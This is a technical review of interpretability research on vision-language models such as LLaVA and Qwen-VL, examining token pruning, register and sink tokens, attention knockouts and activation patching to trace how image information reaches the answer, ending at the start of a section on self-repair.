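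The random baseline shows the same thing with real data. Yang and colleagues ran it three times with different random seeds, and the POPE scores varied by only 0.2 points. Two independent draws of 64 tokens out of 576 have about seven in common, so each run deleted nearly all the tokens that another run kept. Since quite different subsets gave almost the same accuracy, that accuracy can't have depended on one small fixed set of tokens, although the runs may have got different questions right.

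Which tokens suffice also depends on the question. For one kitchen picture, Li and colleagues' method kept 9 tokens for a question about the colour of a knife and 17 for a question about whether refrigerators stood to the left of the stove. Tokens it deleted as irrelevant to the first question may be necessary for answering the second.

Pruning also happens after the encoder has processed the whole image, so if forty tokens survive, each may include information from any patch in the image. Running the encoder on only the corresponding forty patches would be a much harsher test. When a method prunes inside the language model, the text positions and surviving visual tokens can also draw information from the tokens that are later removed, in the layers before pruning.

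In some tests, pruning even improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues randomly deleted about 80% of the visual tokens from LLaVA-OneVision, another model in the same family, and its score on a test with several images per question rose from 59.0 to 61.4. The deleted tokens had evidently been making its answers on that test worse.

A more direct test of use would keep the supposedly redundant tokens and delete the chosen subset. If the model answers correctly in this test too, both groups contain the evidence. If it doesn't, the chosen subset was necessary, although the other tokens may still have raised the model's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

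### Cutting off the image partway through the language model

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, let all the visual tokens enter the language models of LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, then deleted them all after a chosen layer. One-token answers worsened gradually as they deleted the tokens at earlier layers. Answers that had to reproduce both the letter and the wording of an option worsened much more, and captions came close to their normal quality only when the visual tokens remained until late layers.

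The images were the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the output. For a one-token answer, the relevant evidence has to reach the last position only once. It may already be there, or in the question tokens, before the cut, in which case deleting the visual tokens removes a redundant copy. A caption requires new evidence for each word, and the model generates each word from a new position that can draw on the image only in the layers before the cut.

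The same pattern appeared when the models wrote out a reasoning chain before answering. Ghosh and colleagues found that early cuts damaged the caption inside the chain most, the reasoning less and the summary least. When the cut came very early, the models answered less accurately after writing a chain than when they answered directly. So a question with a one-token answer will tend to make a model look less reliant on its visual tokens than a longer task on the same picture would.

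Further training can also hide the loss. Ghosh and colleagues trained the truncated models to imitate the intact ones. Captions recovered almost fully when the cut was deep, but exact answers about charts recovered much less. The retrained models learned new ways to use their remaining layers, so their recovery shows what the earlier layers can be made to provide rather than what the original models relied on.

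Another of their experiments separates the effect of processing visual tokens from the effect of having them present. They replaced the visual tokens at a later layer with the same tokens from an early layer, skipping the processing in between. The captions' meaning hardly changed, however far apart the two layers were. The later layers thus add little to the visual tokens, but the deletion test showed that the model still needs the tokens for captions. Ghosh and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that interchangeability does not imply redundancy.

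Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, measured how much visual computation matters at different depths. They kept every visual token in the sequence but, in selected layers, replaced the results of its attention and MLP computations with averages over 100 examples. The text can still attend to the visual tokens in those layers, but they all supply the same generic content. Across four models and seven benchmarks, treating the early and late layers this way kept about 94% of the original accuracy and cut computation by 55%. They chose the layers on separate validation data by sweeping once from the input side and once from the output side, allowing accuracy there to fall by at most 3% in each sweep. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they could not treat roughly layers 14 to 21 this way without a substantial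 loss of accuracy.

Early and late layers probably tolerate the replacement for different reasons. In the early layers, each token's vector still passes through unchanged, so the evidence remains available to the middle layers. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that by the late layers, the text positions already hold the necessary information. Disturbing only the late layers would therefore have a small effect even in a model that had relied heavily on the image a few layers earlier.

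The average also hides differences between tasks. For LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version, the 3% setting lowered accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.1% on POPE, but from 60.1% to 52.4% on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture. Other tokens seem less able to make up for lost fine detail than for lost information about whether an object is present.

### Local information with many copies

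Neo and colleagues conclude that object information is "highly localized" in the tokens at the object's position. Their comparison with random tokens supports this if "position" includes the surroundings. Ablating 33 tokens there made half of LLaVA 1.5's correct yes/no answers wrong, while ablating 250 tokens spread over the image made none wrong. The neighbourhood that holds most of the evidence, though, is about three to five times as large as the object's own area.

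*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2025) also supports localisation. It reports that when a VLM generates a word for an object or one of its attributes, that word's position attends strongly to the matching region of the image. This shows where the model draws information while it writes, but not whether it could have drawn the same information from elsewhere. Attention is also an unreliable guide to a token's effect.

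Neo and colleagues also examined the tokens' contents with the logit lens, which converts the vector at a given layer into the vocabulary word it most resembles. In late layers, patches on a sweater with a diamond pattern decoded to fragments of "sweater" and "diamond". But most positions didn't simply decode to the name of the object there. Over 170 photographs, the match between decoded words and the objects at those positions peaked at 23.7%, and in a small Qwen2-VL model at 6.5%.

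In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that seemed to count the fruit. When Neo and colleagues ablated those tokens, the description stayed largely the same, and the numbers still appeared at some of the positions. They suspect that the language model produced the numbers itself. Visual tokens can draw on earlier visual tokens in the model's layers, so the model can rebuild such a feature at a position that initially held nothing specific. Decoding a word from a token far from the object is therefore weak evidence that the encoder stored that information there, or that the answer depends on it.

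The evidence that object information is copied to distant patches is weaker than the evidence that it is copied to nearby ones. In LLaVA-Phi, ablating the object and two rings of surrounding patches broke 95% of yes/no answers, so the rest of the image could have contributed little. LLaVA 1.5 kept 36% of its answers after the same ablation, but some of those may be guesses, and the sample was small.

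Pruning results can also be explained without long-range copies, because copying evidence into the ring of tokens around a small object is enough for that evidence to survive most random pruning. Suppose an object covers 13 of 576 tokens, and pruning keeps 64 at random. If only the object's own tokens held the evidence, pruning would remove all of them about 21% of the time. If the 20 tokens around the object also each held enough evidence, pruning would remove all 33 only about 2% of the time.

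## Register, sink and uninformative tokens

Ablating an object and its surroundings leaves the rest of the image intact, including a few blank background patches that attract a lot of attention. If those patches hold a summary of the whole picture, a vision-language model could still answer "dog" with every token near the dog removed. Several groups have removed such patches and found almost no effect, but they didn't all remove the same tokens. Removing a token may also have little effect either because it is empty or because other tokens hold the same content.

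### High-norm tokens in the image encoder

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these patches in vision transformers, the type of network that includes CLIP. Their main example was DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without labels. About 2% of its output vectors had a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the others. These vectors belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as part of a plain wall. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, after a third of the training, and from about layer 15 of 40.

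Darcet and colleagues tested what information the vectors hold by training linear probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a single vector. The class token in the table is an extra vector, not tied to any patch, that the encoder uses to represent the whole image.

| Property to predict | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
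| Object category (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Darcet and colleagues propose that the encoder learns to recognise patches that add nothing new, discards their local content and uses their vectors to collect information about the whole image. A vector at a patch of wall can then encode the dog, so information about the dog remains even when a researcher ablates every patch that shows it. When they trained encoders with extra blank tokens, called registers, the high norms disappeared from the image patches. Researchers now often use "register token" for the high-norm patches as well.

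In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. These neurons respond strongly at the patches that become high-norm tokens. By copying each neuron's strongest activation to another position and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else, they could move the high norm to any patch, or to an extra blank token outside the image. In a smaller DINOv2 model, a probe on this extra token predicted the ImageNet category correctly 84.5% of the time, matching the original high-norm tokens, compared with 73.3% for a patch at the centre.

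Moving a high norm onto a patch also erases what the patch showed. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has a misleading word written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the word, the share of images that fooled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they blanked out the word's pixels.

A large norm doesn't guarantee global content, though. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, to DINOv2. The features in high-norm patches mostly concerned background and texture. Disrupting the strongest of these lowered the similarity between the new and original image representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for features from purpose-built registers. The drop could be small because other tokens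 duplicate the same content, but the focus on background and texture suggests that these patches hold little about objects. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in image generators, a classifier can identify the image's category about 90% of the time from some registers but only about 2% of the time from those with the highest norms.

### Encoder sinks and language-model sinks

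Language models form sinks of their own, usually at the first token of the text or at punctuation marks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some visual tokens become sinks in the same way. Inside the language model, their vectors take on extreme values in the same few dimensions as the first text token. For a vector x, the measure is

φ(x) = max |x(d)| / √(mean of x(k)² over all dimensions k), with the maximum over the sink dimensions d

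In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, the sink dimensions are 1415 and 2533, and a token counts as a sink if its φ is at least 20.

In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) instead began with tokens whose norm in the image encoder was at least 100, usually three to five per image. They found that these tokens had extreme values in different dimensions once in the language model.

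| | Encoder sink | Language-model sink |
|---|---|---|
| Where it forms | In the image encoder | In the first layers of the language model |
| How researchers identify it | Large norm in the encoder | Extreme values in the language model's sink dimensions |
| Extreme dimensions in LLaVA 1.5 | 982, 2494, 3263 | 1415, 2533 |
| Average attention per token | 1.13% | 1.27% |

An ordinary visual token received 0.15%. Kang and colleagues' criterion should miss most encoder sinks because the dimensions differ, so their results don't contradict claims that encoder sinks hold useful content.

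Findings differ on how much attention encoder sinks receive. Luo and colleagues found that the language model gives them about seven times as much attention as other visual tokens while it writes an answer. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, report that the language model largely disregards them. Both groups studied LLaVA 1.5, but Fan and colleagues used a lower norm threshold (75), which may explain part of the difference. The choice of layers may also matter. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention settles on the same image regions for every prompt in early and late layers but depends on the prompt in the middle layers.

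### Do encoder sinks hold a copy of the answer?

Neo and colleagues designed their ablations partly to test whether LLaVA answers mainly from register tokens. They selected visual tokens with norms more than two standard deviations above the mean, 3.1 per image on average, and replaced them with the average visual token. LLaVA 1.5 then lost 5.1% of its correct descriptions, none of its correct yes/no answers and 3.3% of its correct answers to open questions. The corresponding losses for LLaVA-Phi were 7.6%, 0% and 1.9%.

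LLaVA 1.5 showed no loss on only about 40 images, so its true loss could be as high as about 7%. LLaVA-Phi's result of no loss is more reliable because its sample appears to be much larger. But replacing three register tokens damaged LLaVA-Phi's descriptions more than two thirds as much as replacing 100 random tokens. The register tokens may therefore hold something useful, or replacing them may disturb the model in a way that changes its wording.

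Ablating the register tokens rarely broke LLaVA's answers while the object's own tokens were in place. To check whether the registers hold a duplicate of the object's information, a researcher would have to ablate both sets of tokens together. If the registers had been keeping LLaVA 1.5's remaining yes/no answers correct when the object's tokens were ablated, ablating both would break many more than the 15% lost with the object's tokens alone.

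Neo and colleagues didn't test this combination. When they ablated the object and two rings around it, LLaVA-Phi failed almost every time even though register tokens elsewhere in the image stayed intact, so those registers rarely held enough information for the model to identify a small object. LLaVA 1.5 kept about a third of its yes/no answers, so removing the registers as well would be a more useful test in that model.

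To remove the high-norm vectors in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, Jiang and colleagues instead moved the high norms to an extra token in the encoder and didn't pass that token to the language model. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no score changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model evidently didn't need the extra token, but the image patches could still use it in the encoder's later layers and may have picked up the same summary. The intervention also let the former high-norm patches keep their local content, which could have made up for a small loss.

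Luo and colleagues tested whether encoder sinks are sufficient. They had GPT-4o rate 600 image-question pairs from five benchmarks on how complex the image was and how much the question concerned the image as a whole. They then gave the language model either the encoder sinks alone or all the other visual tokens. The model did well with the sinks alone on simple images, but it did better without them on detailed questions about complex images. Some benchmark questions are easy to guess, so showing that the first result reflects visual content would require comparing it with a run that has no image. If the model beats that baseline with each set of tokens alone, both sets hold usable evidence.

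They also decoded individual tokens by passing each through the language model while blocking attention to visual tokens, so that it couldn't pick up information from the rest of the image. Across 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, encoder sinks produced words related to the main object far more often than other tokens did. This fits Neo and colleagues' results if the encoder's summary includes a cat that dominates the picture but leaves out a cup that covers 2% of it.

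Fan and colleagues concluded the opposite, that encoder sinks are placeholders with almost no information about the particular image. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. The closest entry to these averages in the language model's vocabulary was the fragment "igh". Deleting the encoder sinks from LLaVA 1.5 changed its average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8.

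High similarity doesn't rule out such information. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated, image-specific part orthogonal to it, then at a cosine similarity of 0.99 the image-specific part can be a tenth as long as the whole vector. Encoder sinks are unusually long, so a tenth could be enough to encode "cat", and a trained network could use that information even though the nearest vocabulary entry is always "igh". So neither the similarity nor the deletion test can settle whether Luo and colleagues are right about the content.

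The content might also be present but mostly unused. Luo and colleagues suspect that a single projector can't convert both encoder sinks and ordinary tokens well. When they trained a small VLM with a separate projector for each, its score on a science benchmark rose from 57.8 to 60.6. The gain suggests a model can learn to use encoder sinks better, but it doesn't show how much the original model relied on them.

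### Where attention goes when a sink disappears

Kang and colleagues blocked the text positions in LLaVA 1.5 from attending to visual tokens that act as attention sinks in the language model. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. The random control shows that the benchmark could detect the loss of that many useful tokens.

They also measured what the sinks contribute in the intact model, which helps distinguish empty tokens from duplicates. The contribution of token *j* to position *i* through one attention head is

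c(i, j) = ‖A(i, j) W x(j)‖

where A is the attention weight, x(j) is the token's vector and W converts it into what the head writes. Two tokens that both supplied "dog" would both contribute in the intact model, even if either could replace the other. The sinks contributed much less than other visual tokens despite their large attention weights. This favours the view that they are nearly empty, although a short vector can still matter if it points in the right direction. The test also left other visual tokens free to draw on the sinks, so it didn't close every route from them to the answer.

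A sink token can be useful to the model even if it carries no information. The attention weights in a head must sum to one, so when a head has nothing to add, its weight has to go somewhere harmless. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, to other visual tokens. Doing this only in heads that already focused on image content raised accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test for objects, from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero.

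Although attention sinks are important, removing the visual ones does no harm, probably because text sinks replace them. When Fan and colleagues deleted the language-model sinks from the visual tokens, the average score stayed at 52.7, and the attention these tokens had received moved to text sinks in the system prompt, the fixed instructions before the image. Text sinks can absorb unused attention without holding any visual evidence. A more demanding test of this function would disable visual and text sinks together.

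Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, show that a token can attract attention regardless of what it passes on. A token's key helps determine how much attention it attracts, while its value determines what it contributes. They copied either the key or the value of the main text sink to another token and blocked the original sink. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the key raised attention to that token from about 0.02% to at least 3%, while copying the value hardly changed it. The main text sink comes before the image, so its key is the same for every picture and question.

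### Dead tokens

Most uninformative visual tokens aren't sinks. Fan and colleagues grouped the tokens that enter LLaVA 1.5's language model by similarity, using 10,000 photographs. Besides the sinks, they found a group of "dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, that look much the same in every image. They call the remaining 60% or so "alive". The dead tokens become distinct around layer 21 of the CLIP encoder and barely change inside the language model. Together they receive less than 8% of the attention from text to visual tokens in every layer.

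They deleted the dead tokens and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen other tokens.

| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The difference is clearest in locating objects, where deleting dead tokens raised the score by 3.7 points and deleting other tokens, the control, lowered it by 5.5. On general questions, the control lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so an unchanged score after deleting dead tokens is weak evidence that they are empty.

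Their similarity across images is better evidence, since a vector that is the same for every picture carries no information about which picture it came from. Their lack of resemblance to meaningful words is weaker evidence, because most tokens that do show an object fail this test too. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's outline have that object's name among their five closest vocabulary entries when they enter the language model.

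Comparing a run that gives the language model only the dead tokens with a run without an image would show whether the dead tokens hold usable evidence. Another option is to delete the dead tokens after removing half of the alive ones. If the dead tokens duplicate information in the alive ones, deleting them should have a larger effect when fewer alive tokens remain.

Uninformative tokens don't explain why LLaVA 1.5 still gave all the same yes/no answers when Neo and colleagues ablated 250 random tokens. If 40% of the tokens are sinks or dead, about 100 of the 250 would have been uninformative, but the other 150 would still have included 43% of the informative tokens.

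## Alternative routes from the image to the answer

Evidence can also survive outside the visual tokens. Every text position after the image can attend to them, so the question tokens may come to encode "dog" as well. The last position can then get the evidence by a direct route, attending to the visual tokens, and by a text-mediated route, attending to the question tokens. If both routes carry "dog", blocking either one alone may leave the answer unchanged.

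### Knockouts that point to different routes

Neo and colleagues tested the direct route in LLaVA 1.5 on their 100 images with specific questions. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen visual tokens over different ranges of layers. The table gives performance as a share of the intact model's, so 1.00 means no answer became wrong.

| Visual tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
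|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object and its ring hurt performance most in layers 15 to 24, and Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers. But when only one range of layers is blocked, the model can still use those tokens in the others. The losses for layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31 add up to 21 percentage points, while blocking all layers at once produces a loss of 33. The last position can apparently get the same evidence at several depths. The 12-point gap is only about a dozen questions, though, and some of it may arise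 because counting wrong answers misses cases where the model became less confident but still answered correctly.

Even with all layers blocked, two thirds of the answers stayed correct. When Neo and colleagues overwrote the same tokens for the same questions, 87% of the answers became wrong. So at least 54% of the answers depended on those tokens but did not require the last position to attend to them. The reply began with "It is a", so "a" was the last position. The question, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the words "It" and "is" could all still attend to the dog.

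Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They used four LLaVA models and six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" They blocked one connection at a time in a window of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, which has 40 layers:

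| Blocked connection | Layers with the largest effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to last position | – | Negligible, except a slight fall for one question type |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for questions that offer two attributes |
| Image to question | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |

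The early fall came mainly from patches that didn't show the objects in the question, and the later fall mainly from patches that did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the image, then details of the relevant objects, and finally pass both to the last position.

Blocking the direct route in a window of nine layers leaves it open in the other 31, so the negligible effect may be an underestimate. Two important links also don't establish one continuous route. Mueller points out that counterfactual dependence need not carry over from one link to the next. In an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a VLM, the link from the question to the last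 position carries the question itself as well as any image evidence. Blocking it could therefore lower the answer's probability only because the last position can no longer access the question.

Kaduri and colleagues blocked routes in all layers of InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, and asked it to describe 80 photographs. A separate language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original. The F1 score combines the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original with the share of original objects that the new description still mentions. Because the matching is imperfect, the highest score achievable in practice is about 0.8.

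When the generated words could not attend to the visual tokens, the score was 0.4. The model still described the main objects, using only the image information held in the question tokens ("describe the image"), but it left out details such as a bagel under a pigeon. When the question tokens could not attend to the visual tokens, the score fell to 0, even though the generated words could still attend to the whole image.

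That zero doesn't show that the direct route carries nothing. In the three examples that Kaduri and colleagues print, the model repeated "I'm sorry" in one, wrote that it was unable to describe images in another, and wrote that it had no access to visual content in the third. The question tokens may have to register that there is an image before the model will describe it, and we can't tell from a refusal what content the direct route could have delivered. The two knockouts lower the score by 0.4 and 0.8 from the ceiling, and blocking both can't lower it by more than 0.8, so the interaction is −0.4 or lower. For descriptions, the two routes therefore behave more like an AND gate than like redundant copies.

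Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the question tokens hold. They kept only the internal states of the tokens in "describe the image" and then asked yes/no questions about the picture. Accuracy was 70% to 74% for celebrities, artworks and types of scene, but only 47% to 57% for the presence, number and colour of objects, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that the question tokens hold the gist of the image but little of its detail, at least when the model processes them before it receives the specific question.

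In a third route, image information reaches the last position through parts of the role marker "ASSISTANT", rather than directly from the visual tokens or through the question. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a photograph. The prompt ended with "ASSISTANT:", so the colon was the last position. They kept only the attention heads that contributed most to the answer and blocked image information from one text position at a time. Blocking had little effect at the words of the question but a large effect at the colon and at parts of "ASSISTANT". In LLaVA 1.5, allowing image information into only those few positions preserved 97.7% of the logit that the selected heads had produced.

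Kim and colleagues argue that this is why blocking only the last position, as Neo and colleagues did, can't fully cut off the image. Kim and colleagues' own test leaves out the weaker heads, so it may miss some of what the question tokens do.

Direct logit attribution also provides evidence for the direct route, without blocking anything. Because components add to the residual stream, this method can calculate how much each attention output at the last position adds to an answer's logit. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) applies it to pictures that can look like either a bird or a rabbit. In layers 20 to 26, most of attention's contribution to the two answers came from attention to the visual tokens. Image information that arrived through the question's tokens would have counted as attention to text positions instead.

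### Giving the two routes different answers

Salazar, Frank and colleagues, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), patched conflicting evidence into the two routes to see which one the answer followed. Most of their results come from Qwen3-VL-4B. Its tasks were naming an object (recognition), locating an object in the image (localisation), and locating one object relative to another (relations).

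For each task they made 400 synthetic pictures with a coloured shape at the top, bottom, left or right of a white background. The pictures for relations had a second shape in the centre. They also used natural images from existing datasets: 146 for recognition (with questions from Neo and colleagues), 3,407 for localisation and 1,846 for relations. The main prompts asked for a single word without listing the options, and the model was scored on whichever valid answer it ranked highest.

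They paired each image with a counterfactual image for which the same question had a different answer. In the synthetic pairs, only the shape or its position changed. For natural localisation and relations, they flipped the photograph horizontally, which swaps "left" and "right" but keeps the same objects. Flipping doesn't change what an object is, so for natural recognition they paired photographs of different objects, which also differ in many other ways. They used only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

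For an original image x and a counterfactual image x̃, patching a group of tokens G at layer *l* gives

h′(*l*, k) = h(*l*, k; x̃) if position k is in G, and h(*l*, k; x) otherwise

where h is the vector in the residual stream. Salazar and colleagues base the restoration score on the probability of the counterfactual answer instead of a logit difference, and they clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

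In their first test, they patched all question tokens in every layer and left the visual tokens unchanged. For example, the visual tokens might encode a circle while the question tokens came from a run on an image of a square.

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer followed the image | Answer followed the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
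| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

For recognition, patching the visual tokens one layer at a time changed the answer even in late layers, while patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the visual tokens mattered in the early layers, the question tokens in the middle layers and the last position in the final layers. Salazar and colleagues conclude that recognition uses the direct route and relations use the text-mediated one.

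Localisation shifted from the direct route on synthetic pictures to the text-mediated route on photographs. The researchers suggest that a photograph with several objects may require the model to find the right one first. The prompt could also shift the route. When it listed the possible answers, patching the question tokens began to affect recognition, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question without listing answers didn't change the dominant route in any task.

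These shifts may explain part of the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects, while three of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' study include the possible answers. Blocking the direct route had a slight effect for only one type, which doesn't include them.

The pattern also held in larger Qwen3-VL models, although in the 8-billion-parameter version only 79.5% of answers about synthetic relations followed the question tokens. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA 1.5 behaved similarly, except that LLaVA 1.5 used the text-mediated route for localisation even on synthetic pictures.

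### Accuracy with one route blocked

Salazar and colleagues then blocked each connection in all layers. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column compares the intact model with a run on a black image.

| Task and images | Image to last position | Image to question | Question to last position | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −75.5 |
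| Relations, synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | −75.0 |
| Localisation, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −76.0 |
| Recognition, natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | −88.3 |
| Relations, natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | −58.7 |
| Localisation, natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | −33.0 |

On synthetic recognition, none of the three knockouts changed the accuracy, but removing the image reduced the model to guessing. A researcher who ran only the knockouts would conclude that the model hardly used the image.

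Patching had suggested that recognition relied on the direct route, but blocking that route did no harm. To test whether the question tokens could replace the direct route, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the question-token states in every layer with those from a run on the original image. The model chose the right answer on all the synthetic images. On natural images, it was right in 81.9% of cases for recognition, 94.9% for relations and 95.8% for localisation. These percentages cover only questions the intact model had answered correctly. With a black or white image instead of noise, recognition rose to 91.7%, so the noise seems to have interfered with some answers.

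Salazar and colleagues conclude that when the direct route is unavailable, models reroute information through the text and maintain their performance. In text-only models, by contrast, backup components usually compensate only partly.

"Maintain" is too strong for synthetic localisation, because the question tokens contained information about the position but didn't restore the model's normal answer. The 100% for this task means that the correct position ranked above the other three options, but the model's actual first choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. With the original image, it had chosen "center" 184 times and "left" or "right" 216 times. The restoration score, which takes all possible words into account, was only 0.08.

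It's also uncertain which route carried the evidence in the knockouts. Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched the role markers and other special tokens, which Kim and colleagues found to be important in LLaVA. When the last position can't attend to the image, those tokens still can, and they can pass on the information. They could also explain why blocking the last position's attention to the question reduced performance by only 1.5 points on natural relations, even though the answer otherwise followed the question tokens in that task. Salazar and colleagues mention both this explanation and a switch to the direct route, but don't decide between them.

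They don't report blocking both routes at once. If that lowered synthetic recognition accuracy to about 25%, each route could substitute for the other. If accuracy stayed high, the special tokens would have to carry the evidence.

### Whether patching shows the route a model normally uses

Salazar and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do and what it normally does. After a knockout, the remaining routes no longer compete with the blocked one, so weak evidence from them can be enough to determine the answer even if it hardly mattered before. Patching with a counterfactual image leaves every route open, so the answer depends on how much weight each one has. Patching also leaves the question intact because both runs contain the same one, whereas a knockout between the question and the last position disrupts it.

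This makes patching the better guide to normal use, but a route can contribute without determining the answer. As an invented example, suppose the direct route adds 7 to the logit difference between "circle" and "square", the text-mediated route adds 3, and neither ever responds to damage in the other. The probabilities assume only two possible answers.

| Run | Direct route | Text-mediated route | Logit difference | Probability of "circle" |
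|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 3 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Question tokens patched from "square" | 7 | −3 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Direct route blocked | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Text-mediated route blocked | 7 | 0 | 7 | 99.9% |
| Both blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

This model would reproduce the main results for synthetic recognition. Its answer always follows the image when the question tokens conflict with it, and it stays correct when either route is missing. The question tokens supply 30% of the logit difference, but their restoration score is 0.02, which would look like zero on a graph. Both routes contribute the whole time, so the model does no rerouting.

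So the text-mediated route could have been active in parallel all along. The noise experiment makes this more plausible because the inserted question-token states came from an ordinary run, which means the evidence was already in the question tokens before any intervention. Nobody has established whether the last position normally uses that evidence or starts to do so only after losing the direct route. Measuring the question tokens' contribution to the logit difference before and after a knockout would distinguish parallel use from a backup.

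Mueller treats patching as a counterfactual intervention that has the same problem with overdetermination as ablation. Patching the question tokens in an intact run is a form of noising, so it can miss one input of an OR gate. Using a counterfactual image makes the test somewhat more sensitive, because the patched tokens then support a different answer rather than none. But if the visual tokens provide much stronger evidence, the output will still hardly change.

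Patching also can't detect a need for information that both images share. In LLaVA 1.5, as in Qwen3-VL, patching the question tokens had no clear effect on shape recognition. Yet when Salazar and colleagues blocked the connection from the image to the question tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. The two images in each pair both show a single shape, with the same colour and position. If the question tokens must receive this shared information before the last position can use the direct route, patching will miss that need, because the patched states contain the same information. Alternatively, the knockout may have disrupted LLaVA in some unnatural way, in which case the drop would overstate how much the model needs this connection.

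In the patched run, the visual tokens encode one picture and the question tokens another. The model may handle this conflict differently from the normal case, in which both support the same answer. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for testing which components affect each other directly, would limit the conflict to one connection. The replaced activation is passed to only one chosen component, such as an attention head at the last position, while everything else still receives the original.

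## Self-repair after ablation in language models

In the invented model with two parallel routes, blocking one route did not change the other's contribution. With self-repair, the remaining contributions would change. Most of the evidence that this happens in real networks comes from text-only language models.

### Direct effect and total effect

Before computing the logits, the model normalises the residual stream vector at the last position by dividing it by a factor proportional to its length. If this factor stays fixed, each component that writes to this position adds a separate term to the logit of the right word. This term is the component's direct effect, which excludes what later components do with its output. A visual token has no direct effect on the answer because it is at an earlier position.

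The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when all later components run on the damaged stream. One would expect it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation also takes away input that later components need. It is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

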